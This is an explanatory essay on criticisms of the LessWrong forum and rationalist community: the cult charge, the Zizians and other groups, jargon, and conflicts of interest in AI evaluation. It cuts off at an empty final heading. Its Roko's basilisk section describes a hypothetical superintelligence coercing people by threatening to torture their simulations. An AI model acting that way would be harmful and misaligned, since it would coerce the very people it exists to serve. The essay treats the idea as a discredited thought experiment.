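# Criticisms of LessWrong: the cult charge, insularity and the TESCREAL critique

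## What LessWrong is, and the first criticisms of it

LessWrong is a web forum and community blog about reasoning, decision-making and artificial intelligence. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught AI theorist, founded it in 2009. A loose social movement, the rationalist community, grew up around it and is strongest in the San Francisco Bay Area. The forum's users produced much of the early writing on AI alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals their makers or users intend. LessWrong has drawn criticism for nearly as long as it has existed. Some critics call it a cult, and others object that its writers work in isolation from outside experts. Two academics, Timnit Gebru and Émile Torres, place it in a family of ideologies that they label TESCREAL and trace back to eugenics. LessWrong's wiki has a page listing many of the complaints, with the cult charge first.

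### From a blog to a forum

In November 2006 Yudkowsky and the economist Robin Hanson started Overcoming Bias, a group blog about systematic errors in human judgement. Yudkowsky reused his posts from that blog as the first content for LessWrong in early 2009, according to a short history on the EA Forum, the effective altruism movement's discussion site. He grouped the posts by theme, to be read in order, and readers know them as the Sequences. Hanson kept Overcoming Bias as his own blog.

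The Sequences begin with cognitive biases, the predictable mistakes that Daniel Kahneman and other psychologists documented, and present probability theory as the standard to aim for. Under Bayes' theorem, a person who meets new evidence should multiply the old odds of a claim by how many times likelier the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false. Someone who gives a claim odds of 1 to 4, and then meets evidence three times likelier if the claim is true, should move to odds of 3 to 4, or about 43%. Yudkowsky also taught that a belief should determine what its holder expects to observe. Two people arguing over whether a tree makes a sound when it falls in an empty forest expect the same observations and disagree only about the word "sound". His remedy is to have each of them say what they mean without using the word. Other essays range much further, defending the many-worlds interpretation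 of quantum mechanics, for example, and warning that a superintelligent AI could destroy humanity as a side effect of pursuing some other goal.

Many readers found LessWrong through *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality*, a serial that Yudkowsky published from 2010 and whose chapters pointed to posts on the site. In a 2013 survey of 1,636 readers, a quarter said they had found the site this way. Around the same time, users began to leave the forum. Several of its top writers had started their own blogs, including Scott Alexander, Katja Grace and Luke Muehlhauser, according to *rat traps*, an essay on the period in the magazine Asterisk. By 2015 Alexander was comparing the remaining users to "unquiet spirits" haunting a house its founders had left. In 2018 a team under Oliver Habryka rebuilt the software and opened a companion site for technical work, the AI Alignment Forum. Habryka's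 Berkeley nonprofit, Lightcone Infrastructure, now runs both, along with a conference venue called Lighthaven.

Yudkowsky founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, which later became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), in 2000. It hosted LessWrong in the early years and recruited staff and raised money there. The Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR) grew out of LessWrong discussions in 2012 and teaches the forum's methods at retreats and summer camps.

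### Four targets

A complaint about "LessWrong" may concern the site, the community, the organisations nearby or the groups that broke away, and the evidence for each is different. The site consists of posts, votes and moderators' decisions, most of which anyone can read. The community is thousands of people, many of them more loyal to Alexander's blog than to the forum. MIRI, CFAR and Lightcone have staff, donors and managers who are responsible for what happens there. In *Why Are There So Many Rationalist Cults?*, Ozy Brennan, a member of the community, counts perhaps half a dozen small groups with very strange beliefs. The best known are the Zizians, whom reporters have linked to a series of killings and whom the forum eventually banned.

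Evidence about one of these targets can be weak evidence about another, as Michael Anissimov's career shows. He worked for Yudkowsky's institute until it let him go in 2012, and then founded a blog called More Right for neoreaction, an anti-democratic movement that formed around the programmer Curtis Yarvin. His blog is weak evidence about the forum's users, of whom 28 out of 3,060 (0.92%) called themselves neoreactionaries in a 2016 survey. Defenders can also confuse the targets, for example by answering a complaint of mistreatment at an organisation with the fact that LessWrong's comment threads are open to dissent.

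### RationalWiki's verdict

The volunteers of RationalWiki were the first critics to write about the forum at length. The site began in 2007 as a response to Conservapedia, a conservative alternative to Wikipedia. Peter Lipson, a physician, had tried to edit Conservapedia's breast cancer article to include evidence against a supposed link with abortion. After its administrators blocked him, he and several others started their own wiki. RationalWiki is sceptical, secular and progressive, and its house style is mockery. The forum was an obvious subject for it, because members planned to have their bodies frozen for later revival and worried about superintelligent machines.

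The earliest assessment of LessWrong was fairly positive. In his first article about the forum, the RationalWiki editor David Gerard described most of the posts as very interesting and Yudkowsky's work as thought-provoking, but listed a personality cult around Yudkowsky among the bad points. The pseudonymous writer TracingWoodgrains quotes the article in *Reliable Sources*, a long essay about Gerard.

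By March 2021, RationalWiki's *LessWrong* was longer and more critical. It still called the forum's best content "articulate, innovative, and thoughtful", and credited its users with being unusually generous to charity and sometimes changing their minds when they met a good argument. But its summary was "The good bits are not original and the original bits are not good." It said the essays on bias restate Kahneman and the essays on quantum physics present a contested interpretation as settled. It also described the culture as insular and full of jargon, and said the forum no longer looked so much like a cult, but the like-mindedness that had made it look like one remained.

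The editors complained of a narrow set of people, and LessWrong's 2023 survey supports this. Of 558 users, 75% were cisgender men and 79% were non-Hispanic white. The editors also wrote that participants held Silicon Valley libertarianism as their default view and treated it as having no politics. The same survey counts against that, at least as a description of the users: 32% chose "liberal", 25% "libertarian" and 22% "social democratic". The 2021 text still placed LessWrong under MIRI's umbrella, three years after Habryka's team had taken over its development, and so criticised the institute's finances and the forum's culture together.

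### Roko's basilisk

RationalWiki's editors gave the most weight to a July 2010 episode involving Roko's basilisk, an argument that supposedly endangers anyone who understands it. A basilisk is a legendary creature that kills with a glance. Roko was a prolific LessWrong user, and his argument combined two of Yudkowsky's ideas.

One was timeless decision theory, Yudkowsky's theory of how to make choices. The Alignment Forum's wiki page on the affair explains it with a prisoner's dilemma. Two players get $10 each if both cooperate and $1 each if both defect, while a lone defector gets $15 and leaves the other with nothing. Defecting pays better whatever the other player does, so causal decision theory, which counts only what a choice causes, recommends it. But an exact copy of you will make the same move you do, so if you defect, you both get $1 instead of $10. Timeless decision theory treats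 the choice as the output of one computation that you and the copy are both running, so it recommends cooperation.

Roko stretched this across time. Suppose Alice lives now and knows the exact program of Bob, who will exist later, and suppose Bob's program will do things Alice hates unless she leaves him a large sum of money. Alice's knowledge of the program makes the threat effective before there is any Bob. To get from there to a reason for fear, the argument needs a good deal more:

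- Someone builds a superintelligence and gives it the goal Yudkowsky had proposed, "coherent extrapolated volition" (CEV), which is roughly what humanity would want if it knew more and had thought for longer.
- The machine adds up welfare as a strict utilitarian would. More than 150,000 people die every day, so an earlier arrival saves lives, and threatening people who could have hastened it might look worthwhile.
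- It carries out its threats even though punishment can no longer change the past.
- It can simulate people who died long before, and those people ought to care about a simulation as they care about themselves.
- People today can model the machine well enough for its threat to reach them. This is why merely hearing the argument was thought dangerous.

The threat works only if all of these hold. RationalWiki's *Roko's basilisk*, as it stood in March 2021, argued that a person who does not regard the simulated copy as themselves has nothing to fear, so the machine gains nothing by torturing the copy.

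Roko published the argument on 23 July 2010. He wrote that a future AI might punish people who knew about existential risks but gave less than all their disposable income to reducing them. He added that the idea had already given someone at the Singularity Institute terrible nightmares. He concluded that nobody should build an AI with this goal, and he wanted Yudkowsky's proposal changed. He also suggested that worried donors could escape punishment by buying a lottery ticket and promising the winnings to the cause, since on the many-worlds view some version of them would win.

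Yudkowsky replied in the thread, partly in capitals. He called Roko an idiot and wrote that thinking in detail about blackmailing superintelligences was the only thing that could give them a motive to go through with it. Within four hours he had deleted Roko's post and every comment under it. He wrote in a notice that psychological damage to some readers was sufficient reason for the deletion, even if everything else in the post was false, which was "hopefully the case". He also banned the topic, and Roko left the forum and deleted his own posts. Another user threatened to email right-wing bloggers each time a moderator censored a post, to make a global catastrophe very slightly more likely.

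The ban lasted about five years and made the argument famous. A few months after the deletion, an anonymous editor added a passage to RationalWiki's coverage about an idea so terrible that LessWrong had to suppress it, adding "Yes they really do believe that." A full article followed. The editor who started it later said he did so because LessWrong readers who knew the idea was silly were still frightened by it, could not discuss it on the forum, and were writing to him, and he could not answer everyone by email. In July 2014 David Auerbach covered the story in Slate under the headline "The Most Terrifying Thought Experiment of All Time". He described LessWrong's users as "freaked out" and wrote that at least some of them accepted every premise. Within a day or so, Wikipedia's article on LessWrong had a section on the basilisk.

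### What Yudkowsky and his users believed

Yudkowsky wrote on Reddit that he had foolishly yelled at Roko out of shock that someone who believed he had found an idea that would get its readers tortured had immediately posted it on the public internet. He said he had never thought Roko's version was right. In his view, an AI with humane goals would not torture people, and any AI would prefer to have its threat believed and then avoid using resources to carry it out. He added that nobody on Earth knew enough to expose themselves to such blackmail, even on purpose. He had worried about the whole class of similar ideas, in case one of them could work, and he thought the decent policy towards a possible information hazard (an idea that does harm merely by spreading) was to keep quiet about it.

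This fits what he wrote in 2010 better than his critics allow, though it is gentler in tone. In the original comment, he doubted that anyone knew enough to be at risk, but he also wrote that Roko's post "potentially gives superintelligences an increased motive to do extremely evil things". Readers who concluded that he took the danger seriously, as a possibility he could not rule out, were right, but they were wrong to assume that everyone else on the forum shared his worry.

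Rob Bensinger, a LessWrong writer who worked at MIRI, wrote about that mistake in 2015, after the ban had ended. He said other users had promptly rejected Roko's argument, but the ban kept them from saying so in the one place a curious outsider would look, and he put much of the blame for the resulting myth on the moderators. He also pointed out that retellings had reversed the argument. Roko had offered the threat of torture as a reason not to build the machine, but RationalWiki, and then the press, presented it as a sort of Pascal's wager for extracting donations. Bensinger could find no example of anyone using it that way. The moderation failed, as both RationalWiki's editors and Bensinger agree, and Yudkowsky himself later called the deletion "a huge mistake". It drew attention to the idea he wanted forgotten and removed the rebuttals along with the argument.

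It is harder to establish what users believed, partly because the thread was gone. RationalWiki's editors reported that some commenters thought reading the post had raised their own risk of punishment. According to the Alignment Forum page, commenters broadly rejected the idea, and no outlet ever cited evidence of widespread belief apart from the ban. Gwern, a long-standing user, thought only a few people took it very seriously. Survey respondents quoted under the *2016 LessWrong Diaspora Survey Analysis* were also dismissive. One called the basilisk "silly and mildly off-putting", and another regretted that the fuss had kept people from more plausible ideas of the kind. These few volunteers' remarks prove little by themselves. Some users were distressed, including Roko, who later wished he had never come across any of these ideas and put the chance of harm at something like 1 in 500. But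 people can lose sleep over an idea they think is almost certainly false, so the nightmares don't show how many accepted the argument.

RationalWiki's editors made a more careful and stronger claim than the one the press repeated. They conceded that neither LessWrong nor Yudkowsky believed the basilisk was true, but argued that both promoted almost every premise it needs. That is a largely fair description of the Sequences. But the argument fails if a rational agent ignores blackmail, as Yudkowsky held it would.

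### The dispute over David Gerard

LessWrong's defenders also object to Gerard's role in telling the story. Gerard, who wrote much of RationalWiki's material on the forum, had been a Wikipedia administrator since 2004. He joined LessWrong in October 2010 and posted more than three thousand comments there, most of them civil, before he turned against it. TracingWoodgrains examined the edit histories and found that Gerard had revised RationalWiki's basilisk article hundreds of times. He began editing Wikipedia's LessWrong article two days after the Slate piece and became its most frequent editor. He removed favourable material and fought to keep a line implying that the taboo had lasted until 2015, despite objections from other editors, who held that users had been discussing the topic normally before then.

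The more serious accusation is that Gerard relied on sources that traced back to his own work, although Wikipedia forbids editors to cite their own research. He helped his friend Elizabeth Sandifer with a book, *Neoreaction: A Basilisk*, which cites the RationalWiki article he had worked on. He then used an essay about that book, by another acquaintance, to support a passage in Wikipedia tying LessWrong to neoreaction. Gerard declined to comment for the essay making this accusation. In 2017, on his last visit to LessWrong, he had argued that sources referring back to him only showed he was an expert on the subject. In February 2021 the New York Times published an article about Scott Alexander, for which Gerard had supplied material. Wikipedia's editors then voted to ban him from editing about Alexander.

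TracingWoodgrains admits to not being neutral, and one reader commented that the essay understated the forum's ties to neoreaction. But Gerard's edits are public, so anyone can check them. They explain much of why the basilisk and neoreaction were so prominent to people who looked up LessWrong. However, another administrator, Sandstein, had added the basilisk section to the Wikipedia article the day before Gerard first edited it.

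## Is it a cult?

The best evidence for the cult charge comes from members and former members, so the charge does not depend on Gerard. Yudkowsky teaches a way of thinking that he believes most people lack, and many in the rationalist community believe they belong to one of the few groups with a chance of saving humanity from AI. In the Bay Area, many members share houses, and some have several partners within the community. A few small groups that formed in this community have seriously harmed people.

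Journalists noticed the religious overtones as early as 2012, when Nitasha Tiku profiled New York's rationalists for the New York Observer under a headline that began "Faith, Hope, and Singularity". In 2023 Ellen Huet reported in Bloomberg Businessweek on mental breakdowns and allegations of sexual misconduct in the Bay Area. She wrote that the movement "valorizes extremes", which can give members clarity but can also "provide cover for destructive or despicable behavior". Greg Epstein, a humanist chaplain at Harvard, told the New York Times in 2025 that, given the billions of dollars at stake and the group's "eccentric vision", it would not have to be much more "cult-y" to count as a cult.

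In September 2026 the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, warning that AI could cause human extinction, and public attention to AI risk surged. The most hostile version of the charge appeared the following month in SE Gyges's *AI Safety Is Mostly A Sex Cult In Berkeley, California* (2026), which calls the field's centre "a sex cult started by a fan fiction author" and everyone else working on AI safety in effect a smokescreen. Gyges points out that Yudkowsky introduced DeepMind's founders to the investor Peter Thiel, and that Sam Altman credits him with a critical part in the decision to start OpenAI. Gyges also quotes Roon, a pseudonymous OpenAI employee, who mocked Yudkowsky's circle for its "sex cult" and in the same exchange called him one of the century's most powerful philosophers.

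This is good evidence that Yudkowsky has influence but poor evidence of a cult, because whether a group is a cult depends on how much it controls its members. Epstein's remark has the same weakness, since a group can spend billions on an eccentric vision and still let its members come and go freely. In *The Zizians and the Rationalist death cults* (2025), Max Read asked a better question, which is why the movement has been a breeding ground for so many cult-like groups.

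### Leverage Research and Black Lotus

Ozy Brennan published the fullest attempt at an answer in August 2025. Brennan interviewed ten people associated with groups on the edge of the community, and others who knew its early years. Some were Brennan's exes or former clients, and one was the father of Brennan's child's best friend. These ties made the interviews unusually candid, but the sample came largely through one person's acquaintances. To avoid arguing about what a cult is, Brennan calls the groups "dysfunctional". Another neutral term is "high-demand group", which means a group that claims much of its members' time, loyalty and private life.

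Leverage Research was an independent research organisation that tried to build a complete theory of psychology. Its researchers charted how a person's goals and beliefs connected, and practised "belief reporting", in which they resolved to tell the truth and then said what they "really" believed. Someone who was briefly irritated with their partner might report not loving them and end the relationship. Later the researchers took up bodywork, and came to think that mental processes could pass between people through tiny facial expressions. They called these processes demons, at first as a metaphor. Many researchers became convinced that the occult could really manipulate the subconscious, and even deciding whose turn it was to pick up the groceries meant working around somebody's beliefs about demons. Leverage eventually split into factions that fought one another with occult rituals.

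Nobody at Leverage seems to have planned this. Interviewees were clear that there was no single wrongdoer, and Brennan describes a trainer who broke people down in six-hour sessions and could not sleep because of panic attacks from her own sessions. But the researchers lived together and dated one another, Leverage provided meals, transport and help in a mental health crisis, and some who left felt helpless outside the group.

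Black Lotus was a camp at the Burning Man festival, led by a man whom Brennan describes as an alleged rapist. He built a system of ideas on a tabletop roleplaying game and taught that people are selfish and constantly deceive themselves and others. When a follower objected to his behaviour, he consulted several others, and if only one took his side, he sent that one to talk to the objector. He also persuaded some people that he would achieve extraordinary things once he stopped being depressed, and that no sacrifice to cure him was therefore too great. One former member thought the cynical teaching did more harm than the sexual boundary violations or the pressure to take drugs. Another, who had been stuck in a dead-end job, was grateful to have learned there that he could manage a dozen people.

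### The Zizians

The third group formed around Ziz LaSota, a computer engineering graduate who moved to the Bay Area to join the effective altruism and rationality movements. She and her friends lived first on boats and later in box trucks. They were vegan anarchists who believed that the two halves of a brain can have different genders and conflicting interests. They don't call themselves Zizians or accept that they have a leader.

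According to Brennan, they also held an obscure version of decision theory on which you should always escalate when threatened. The sensible idea behind it is that people gain nothing by threatening you if they know you never give in, so refusing can be a good policy even when it does you serious harm in a particular case. But the policy can't deter someone who doesn't know about it, such as a landlord who wants his rent.

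The community's institutions had turned against LaSota years before the first killing. CFAR stopped inviting her after several staff members raised concerns. In 2019 she and three others protested at a CFAR event, two of them in robes and masks, and police arrested all four. Another rationalist then published an anonymous warning, coining the name "Zizians" and calling them a cult. LessWrong and the community's meetups banned the group, but it still found new people, at least one of whom had discovered the community through a CFAR event.

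Six people have died in four incidents:

| When and where | Who died | The case |
|---|---|---|
| November 2022, California | A member, shot by the group's landlord during an alleged attack on him | Two members face a murder charge, on the theory that their attack provoked the shot; trial due in January 2027 |
| December 2022, Pennsylvania | Another member's parents | Prosecutors charged the member with murder in June 2026 |
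| January 2025, California | The same landlord, who was due to testify about the first attack | An associate of the group awaits trial for murder |
| January 2025, Vermont | A Border Patrol agent and a member, in a shootout at a traffic stop | The surviving member has pleaded not guilty; prosecutors want the death penalty |

Reports of the death toll differ mainly in what they count. CBS News lists all six as killings, Fortune (2026) refers to six deaths, and Read wrote of "at least six murders". Two of the dead belonged to the group, one shot by the landlord and the other in the exchange of fire with border agents. Members or associates allegedly murdered the other four, which matches the number of murders that federal prosecutors connect to the group. None of these figures includes a member's suicide in 2018, which one anonymous rationalist blamed on the group's sleep experiments.

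By autumn 2026 nobody had stood trial for any of the six deaths. A hearing in the Vermont case on 28 September was the first in more than a year, Alan Keays reported in *‘If you can’t do it, I’ll do it’* (2026). The member accused of killing her parents has been in jail in Maryland since February 2025 on other charges, according to The Baltimore Banner. She denied the killings in an open letter, and The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) quoted her as writing "My friends and I aren’t a murder cult". LaSota is not charged with murder. Her gun and trespassing cases in Maryland were awaiting a competency evaluation in June, VTDigger (2026) reported, and she has pleaded not guilty to a federal charge of being an armed fugitive.

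### Why the groups went wrong

Academics who study abusive groups often treat the beliefs as an excuse and attribute the harm to isolation, lost sleep or a manipulative leader. Most of Brennan's interviewees stressed that in their groups the beliefs were the core of the problem. Rationalists admire "taking ideas seriously", which means acting on everything that follows from a belief, and "agency", which means pursuing your goals even if you have to break rules. A mistake about decision theory is therefore more dangerous for someone who lives by it than for someone who only writes papers about it.

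Brennan's best example is the man accused of murdering the landlord. He seems to have had little contact with LaSota beyond reading her blog, and if so, nobody was in a position to deprive him of sleep or cut him off from friends. But prosecutors allege that he wanted to stop a witness from testifying, a common motive for murder that can be explained without decision theory. Brennan admits that any account of the Zizians is speculative, and says this is because they have no former members. But one of the four people arrested in 2019 told Rolling Stone that they had broken contact with the group in 2022, before the first attack on the landlord.

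Isolation made it easier to believe strange things. People check their beliefs against the people around them, so four friends who already agree can make nonsense seem reasonable. Leverage's research groups hid their work even from one another, so the saner groups could not correct the rest. The wider community added to the isolation by putting Leverage's staff on the defensive at parties, so they stopped going.

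The belief that AI may soon end the world also made everything else seem more important. Many people who hold it lack the skills to work on the problem, and some tried to repair themselves instead, in tense conversations about psychology that could last ten hours. Members were often unable to push back or leave because many were poor, traumatised or mentally ill, and a disproportionate number were transgender people with few other places to go.

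Vulnerable members and enormous stakes are not enough to ruin a group. Mike Blume was depressed, lonely and unemployed when he joined Benton House, the first rationalist group house, and he told Brennan that he got out of bed because the future of the universe depended on it. He learned to program and found a job. Brennan thinks Benton House fared better than the groups that went bad because it spent its time on things that could visibly succeed or fail. CFAR developed psychological techniques, but it mostly tried them on outside volunteers for about an hour each and dropped any that did not seem to help.

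The same pattern appeared inside Leverage, where the team that incubated a cryptocurrency stayed more functional than the teams that spent their days examining one another's minds. This is the study's most useful comparison because both kinds of team had the same employer and much the same culture. But it doesn't establish the direction of causation. Practical work may have kept people sane, or the most distressed people may have been drawn to the long conversations.

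### Jessica Taylor's account

The organisations at the centre of the community have faced similar accusations. In October 2021 Jessica Taylor, a former MIRI researcher, wrote on LessWrong that much of what people had found alarming about Leverage had also happened around MIRI and CFAR. She described secrecy between colleagues, the strain of believing that a few people would decide the world's fate, and her own psychotic episode in 2017. But she objected to the word "cult" because it implied that normal companies are much better for their employees than she believed.

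Hundreds of comments followed. Scott Alexander argued that Taylor had left out a smaller circle of friends, critical of both organisations, and that the breakdowns clustered there. He later updated his comment after speaking to the best-known person in that circle, who disagreed. The two agreed that several people in the same part of the community had become psychotic around 2017, but not about why. Psychosis often begins in early adulthood, so a community of several thousand mostly young people would have some cases anyway, and nobody in the thread could say how many to expect. Taylor's account is better evidence about MIRI's working conditions, which she saw first-hand, than about what caused other people's illnesses.

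When Brennan interviewed her four years later, Taylor traced the trouble to rationalists' distrust of mainstream science and other ordinary authorities. In her view, some people try to think for themselves and do it badly, and others look for somebody more trustworthy than the experts. "They do outsource their thinking to others, but not to the typical authorities," she said.

### The replies

Yudkowsky was writing about this danger before LessWrong existed. In "Every Cause Wants To Be A Cult" (2007), he argued that a group doesn't need a bad idea or a wicked leader to become cultish, because ordinary loyalty to one's own side is enough. Any group with a cause drifts that way unless its members keep working against it, much as a house warms up in summer unless somebody runs the air conditioning. He thought people should ask how cultish a group is, and where. In "Cultish Countercultishness",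 from the same year, he criticised people who ask nervously whether a group is a cult, as if there were only two kinds of group and they just needed reassurance about this one.

These essays show only that Yudkowsky saw the risk. His behaviour is better evidence that he avoided it, because it is not what one would expect of a cult leader who wanted obedience. Brennan, who blames the Sequences for promising readers more than any method of thinking can deliver, also reports that he has kept his distance from community-building since Benton House. He surrounds himself with people who disagree with him, discourages social isolation, and rarely tells his fans to do anything except read his fiction.

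In 2025 a LessWrong user answered Epstein's remark by going through ten warning signs listed by the American cult specialist Rick Ross. The user found that only one applied, the feeling among members that they are never good enough. On the others, the user argued that rationalists have no leader to obey, argue constantly, and stay on good terms with the "post-rationalists" who have left.

That score is too generous. One of the signs is the existence of books, articles or programmes that document a group's abuses, and Huet's article is that kind of record. The user thought the sign was about a group's complaints against its critics, and answered that rationalists do not dwell on those. The user also mixed up rationalism and effective altruism, citing GiveWell, an effective altruism charity, as evidence of open finances and a contest on the effective altruists' forum as evidence of welcoming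 criticism.

Commenters objected more broadly that most Mormons would also say their church is not a cult, and could write a similar list of answers. One critic had opened an account just to say that the post protested too much, and readers upvoted the comment. A defender thought that no typical cult would upvote such criticism. Someone from a strict religious background replied that evangelists in that religion were also told to listen to doubts, while never having any of their own.

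The objection is valid for an insider's impressions, but some of the answers are facts that outsiders can check. For example, Taylor published her accusations on LessWrong, and the forum's staff left them up.

### Ten signs and four targets

Ross's list gives very different results for the site, the community, the organisations and the small groups. The table merges his two signs about abuse into one, and does the same with his two about a leader's claim to the truth. Leverage was an organisation with staff, but the table puts it with the small groups because of how its members lived.

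| Warning sign | The site | The community | MIRI, CFAR and Lightcone | Leverage, Black Lotus and the Zizians |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Authority that answers to nobody | No; most moderation is public | No; nobody can give orders | No; they have boards and donors | Yes in Black Lotus; Leverage had no single wrongdoer, and the Zizians deny having a leader |
| No tolerance for questions | Only over Roko's basilisk | No | Partly, on Taylor's account | Largely yes |
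| Hidden finances | Does not apply | Does not apply | No; US charities file public returns | Little known |
| Fear of persecution or conspiracy | No | Some distrust of journalists | No | Strong among the Zizians |
| No legitimate reason to leave | No | No | No | Leaving Leverage could cost someone a job, home and friends together |
| Reports and records of abuse | Few | Some | Some | Many |
| Members never feel good enough | Unclear | Yes | Likely, given the stakes | Yes |
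| A leader who is always right | No | No | No | Nearest in Black Lotus |

It is therefore wrong to call the LessWrong site a cult, and a stretch to call the whole community one. The term fairly describes Black Lotus and the worst parts of Leverage. The Zizians are by far the most dangerous of the three groups, but they are harder to classify because they have no acknowledged leader and so fit the list badly. One commenter under the 2025 post made the more defensible charge that rationalism spawns cults without being one itself.

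### How common are harmful groups?

For that charge to count against the community, harmful groups must be more common there than elsewhere. One of Brennan's interviewees doubted that they are, and suspected that rationalists are only "more interestingly dysfunctional" than other people. Nobody has measured this, but an illustrative calculation shows what the answer depends on. Suppose there have been six harmful groups, which is on the high side because Brennan's half-dozen strange groups include some that did no harm. Suppose also that comparable subcultures produce one harmful group for every 5,000 people, a figure invented for this example.

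| Who counts as the community | People | One harmful group per | Compared with the invented rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| A Bay Area core (assumed) | 1,000 | 167 people | 30 times as high |
| Respondents to the 2016 survey | 3,060 | 510 people | 10 times as high |
| Active members worldwide (assumed) | 10,000 | 1,667 people | 3 times as high |
| All regular readers (assumed) | 100,000 | 16,667 people | A third as high |

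With the same six groups, the community's rate looks terrible or better than average depending on who counts as a member. Counting only the three groups that Brennan names would halve every rate. The calculation also divides the number of groups that formed over some fifteen years by the number of people in the community at one moment. Many more people have passed through in that time, so the true rates are lower.

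The right denominator depends on whose risk is being measured. All three named groups drew on people in or around the Bay Area community, so the smaller denominators are closer to right for someone who moves to Berkeley, without savings or other friends, to help save the world. Someone who reads the forum at home faces a tiny risk, best estimated with the largest denominator. A commenter under the 2025 post suggested that rationalist spaces attract people who have already left one cult and are prone to join another. If so, some of these people would have ended up in a harmful group anyway, and even a high rate would overstate the community's part in it.

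## Jargon, a closed circle and alignment claims without peer review

Complaints about how LessWrong's writers argue and whom they listen to matter to every reader, because they bear on whether the posts are right. The cult charge hardly concerns most readers, who never move to Berkeley or join a group.

### A private vocabulary

RationalWiki complained that LessWrong's users look down on academic philosophy and so reinvent it under new names. Its examples were "requiredism" for compatibilism and "the fallacy of gray" for the continuum fallacy.

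Yudkowsky's word "requiredism" doesn't mean quite the same thing as "compatibilism". Compatibilists hold that people can have free will even if earlier events determine everything they do. Requiredism is the stronger view that choice and responsibility need determinism, because an act that nothing determined would be an accident and not your doing. The view wasn't new, since the philosopher R. E. Hobart had defended it in the journal Mind in 1934. A reader who knows only the word "requiredism" can't use it to look up Hobart or the decades of objections to him.

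Less is lost when LessWrong writers say "fallacy of gray" instead of "continuum fallacy". Someone commits the fallacy of gray by arguing that nobody is perfectly good, so nobody is better than anybody else. The textbook example of the continuum fallacy is the argument that no exact number of hairs separates the bald from the hairy, so there is no difference between them. Both arguments ignore differences of degree, and Yudkowsky's term is easier to remember.

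"Ugh field" is the most useful of the forum's coinages. It means the distaste that builds up around something, such as an unopened tax letter, until a person avoids even thinking about it. Clinical psychologists study much the same thing under the name "experiential avoidance". The forum's term makes the habit easier to notice in oneself, but people who look up the clinicians' term can find research on treatments.

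Some of the vocabulary is an in-joke. When search engines began suggesting "cult" to people who typed the forum's name, some users started writing "phyg", which is "cult" with each letter moved thirteen places along the alphabet. Members use other phrases without noticing that they are jargon. *An Alignment Journal* (MacKinlay and Riedel, 2026) announced a new academic journal and was meant for scientists everywhere as well as the forum. A reader listed the phrases that would put outsiders off, including "counterfactually positive impact" and "credibly status-accruing". One of the team thanked the reader and explained that "it's just how we tend to talk".

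The habit does more harm in research. Mechanistic interpretability is the attempt to work out what the parts inside a neural network compute. Researchers in natural language processing, an older branch of computer science, complain that newcomers to mechanistic interpretability "reinvent" or "rediscover" existing methods because they stay away from mainstream academic venues, according to the Transformer article *The perils of AI safety's insularity*.

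### Who answers the survey

The evidence that LessWrong's readers are alike comes mainly from the forum's own surveys, such as the *2023 Unofficial LessWrong Census/Survey*, in which 75% of 558 respondents were cisgender men. That survey was open to anyone who identified with the forum, and the organiser also invited people who never posted, people who mostly read other rationalist blogs, and fans of Yudkowsky's Harry Potter serial.

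The 558 respondents chose to take the survey, so the 75% may be off by more than the roughly four percentage points expected with a random sample. Suppose that 60 of every 100 readers are cisgender men, and that a fifth of them answer surveys but only a tenth of other readers do. Then 12 cisgender men and 4 others reply, and 75% of respondents are cisgender men. To get the same figure from an evenly split readership, cisgender men would have to be three times as likely to answer. A gap that big is unlikely, so the readership is very probably mostly male, but the survey doesn't show by how much.

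A sample like this can show that a certain kind of person uses the forum. About 120 respondents called themselves social democrats, for example, which refutes any claim that the forum has none. The sample can't show whether the forum's arguments are wrong. A uniform readership is a reason to expect that certain mistakes will go unnoticed, and the remedy is criticism from outside the forum.

### Friends, funders and partners

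In *Sex, AI, and the Apocalypse*, the software engineer Ian Duncan (2026) argued that such outsiders are scarce where they matter most. People who started out in the rationalist subculture now staff the AI companies, the institutes that assess those companies and the charities that fund safety research. They are often one another's friends, funders and sexual partners. Duncan calls them "a social scene" and doesn't allege a conspiracy. One of his examples is the winter solstice ceremony of December 2025, which drew nearly five hundred people to a Berkeley music hall, including employees of organisations trying to build or contain AI. The ceremony's founder, Raymond Arnold, who helps run LessWrong, told them he didn't think humanity would survive.

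Transformer traced one set of these ties. METR, a nonprofit that tests the leading AI models, began as a project of the Alignment Research Center. Paul Christiano, who founded the center, had worked at OpenAI and later became head of safety at the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation. He is married to a senior AI adviser at Coefficient Giving, a foundation that had put more than $205 million into AI work since January 2024. The magazine's sources thought people generally handled the tensions from such ties in good faith. Transformer itself gets most of its money from Coefficient Giving, as it disclosed.

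In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*, Joe Bak-Coleman (2026) looked at the AI Evaluator Forum, a group of twelve research organisations that includes METR. Billionaires invest in AI companies and also fund charities, the charities set up evaluators, and staff move among all three. The head of one evaluator had previously worked for OpenAI, a university centre, a grant-making charity and a forecasting institute. Under METR's own policy, the test is whether a reasonable outsider who knew the full details would trust an assessment materially less. Bak-Coleman suggests imagining the same arrangement with BP and Shell as the companies.

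A follow-up, Bak-Coleman's *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (2026), examines the evaluators' independence rules. Their check on employment misses recent jobs, past consulting and pending job offers. The rules are also lenient about family and friends, and donors may hold undisclosed stakes in AI companies. Ordinary rules could close most of these gaps. Evaluators could declare several years of past work, stand aside when a partner or close friend works for the company, and publish their donors' holdings. An evaluator's hope of being invited back is harder to deal with. As long as the company decides who gets access, an evaluator that writes a harsh report may lose its next job, so a regulator or another third party would have to make that decision.

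These ties could bias people in two directions. Friends who share a belief in catastrophe may exaggerate the danger, and people with financial ties to AI companies may be too lenient with them. Money is a poor explanation for Duncan's own opening example, Jacob Coxon, whose resignation from Anthropic set off the recent alarm, because he left two months before his shares vested. The evidence for leniency is better. Raymond Douglas (2026) pointed out in *The Siren Song of the Inside Game* that Coefficient Giving once made one of its largest grants to obtain a seat on OpenAI's board, but has never directly funded campaigns for a pause in AI development. Douglas also thinks junior safety researchers are too cautious about criticising the companies. Connor Williams (2026) came to a similar conclusion about the wider movement in *Effective Altruism is Too Tied to the AI Industry to Stop It*.

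Douglas published the essay on LessWrong, where anyone could read and answer it. The conflicts of interest involve funders, evaluators and companies, most of which the forum's staff do not control.

### Work that skipped the journals

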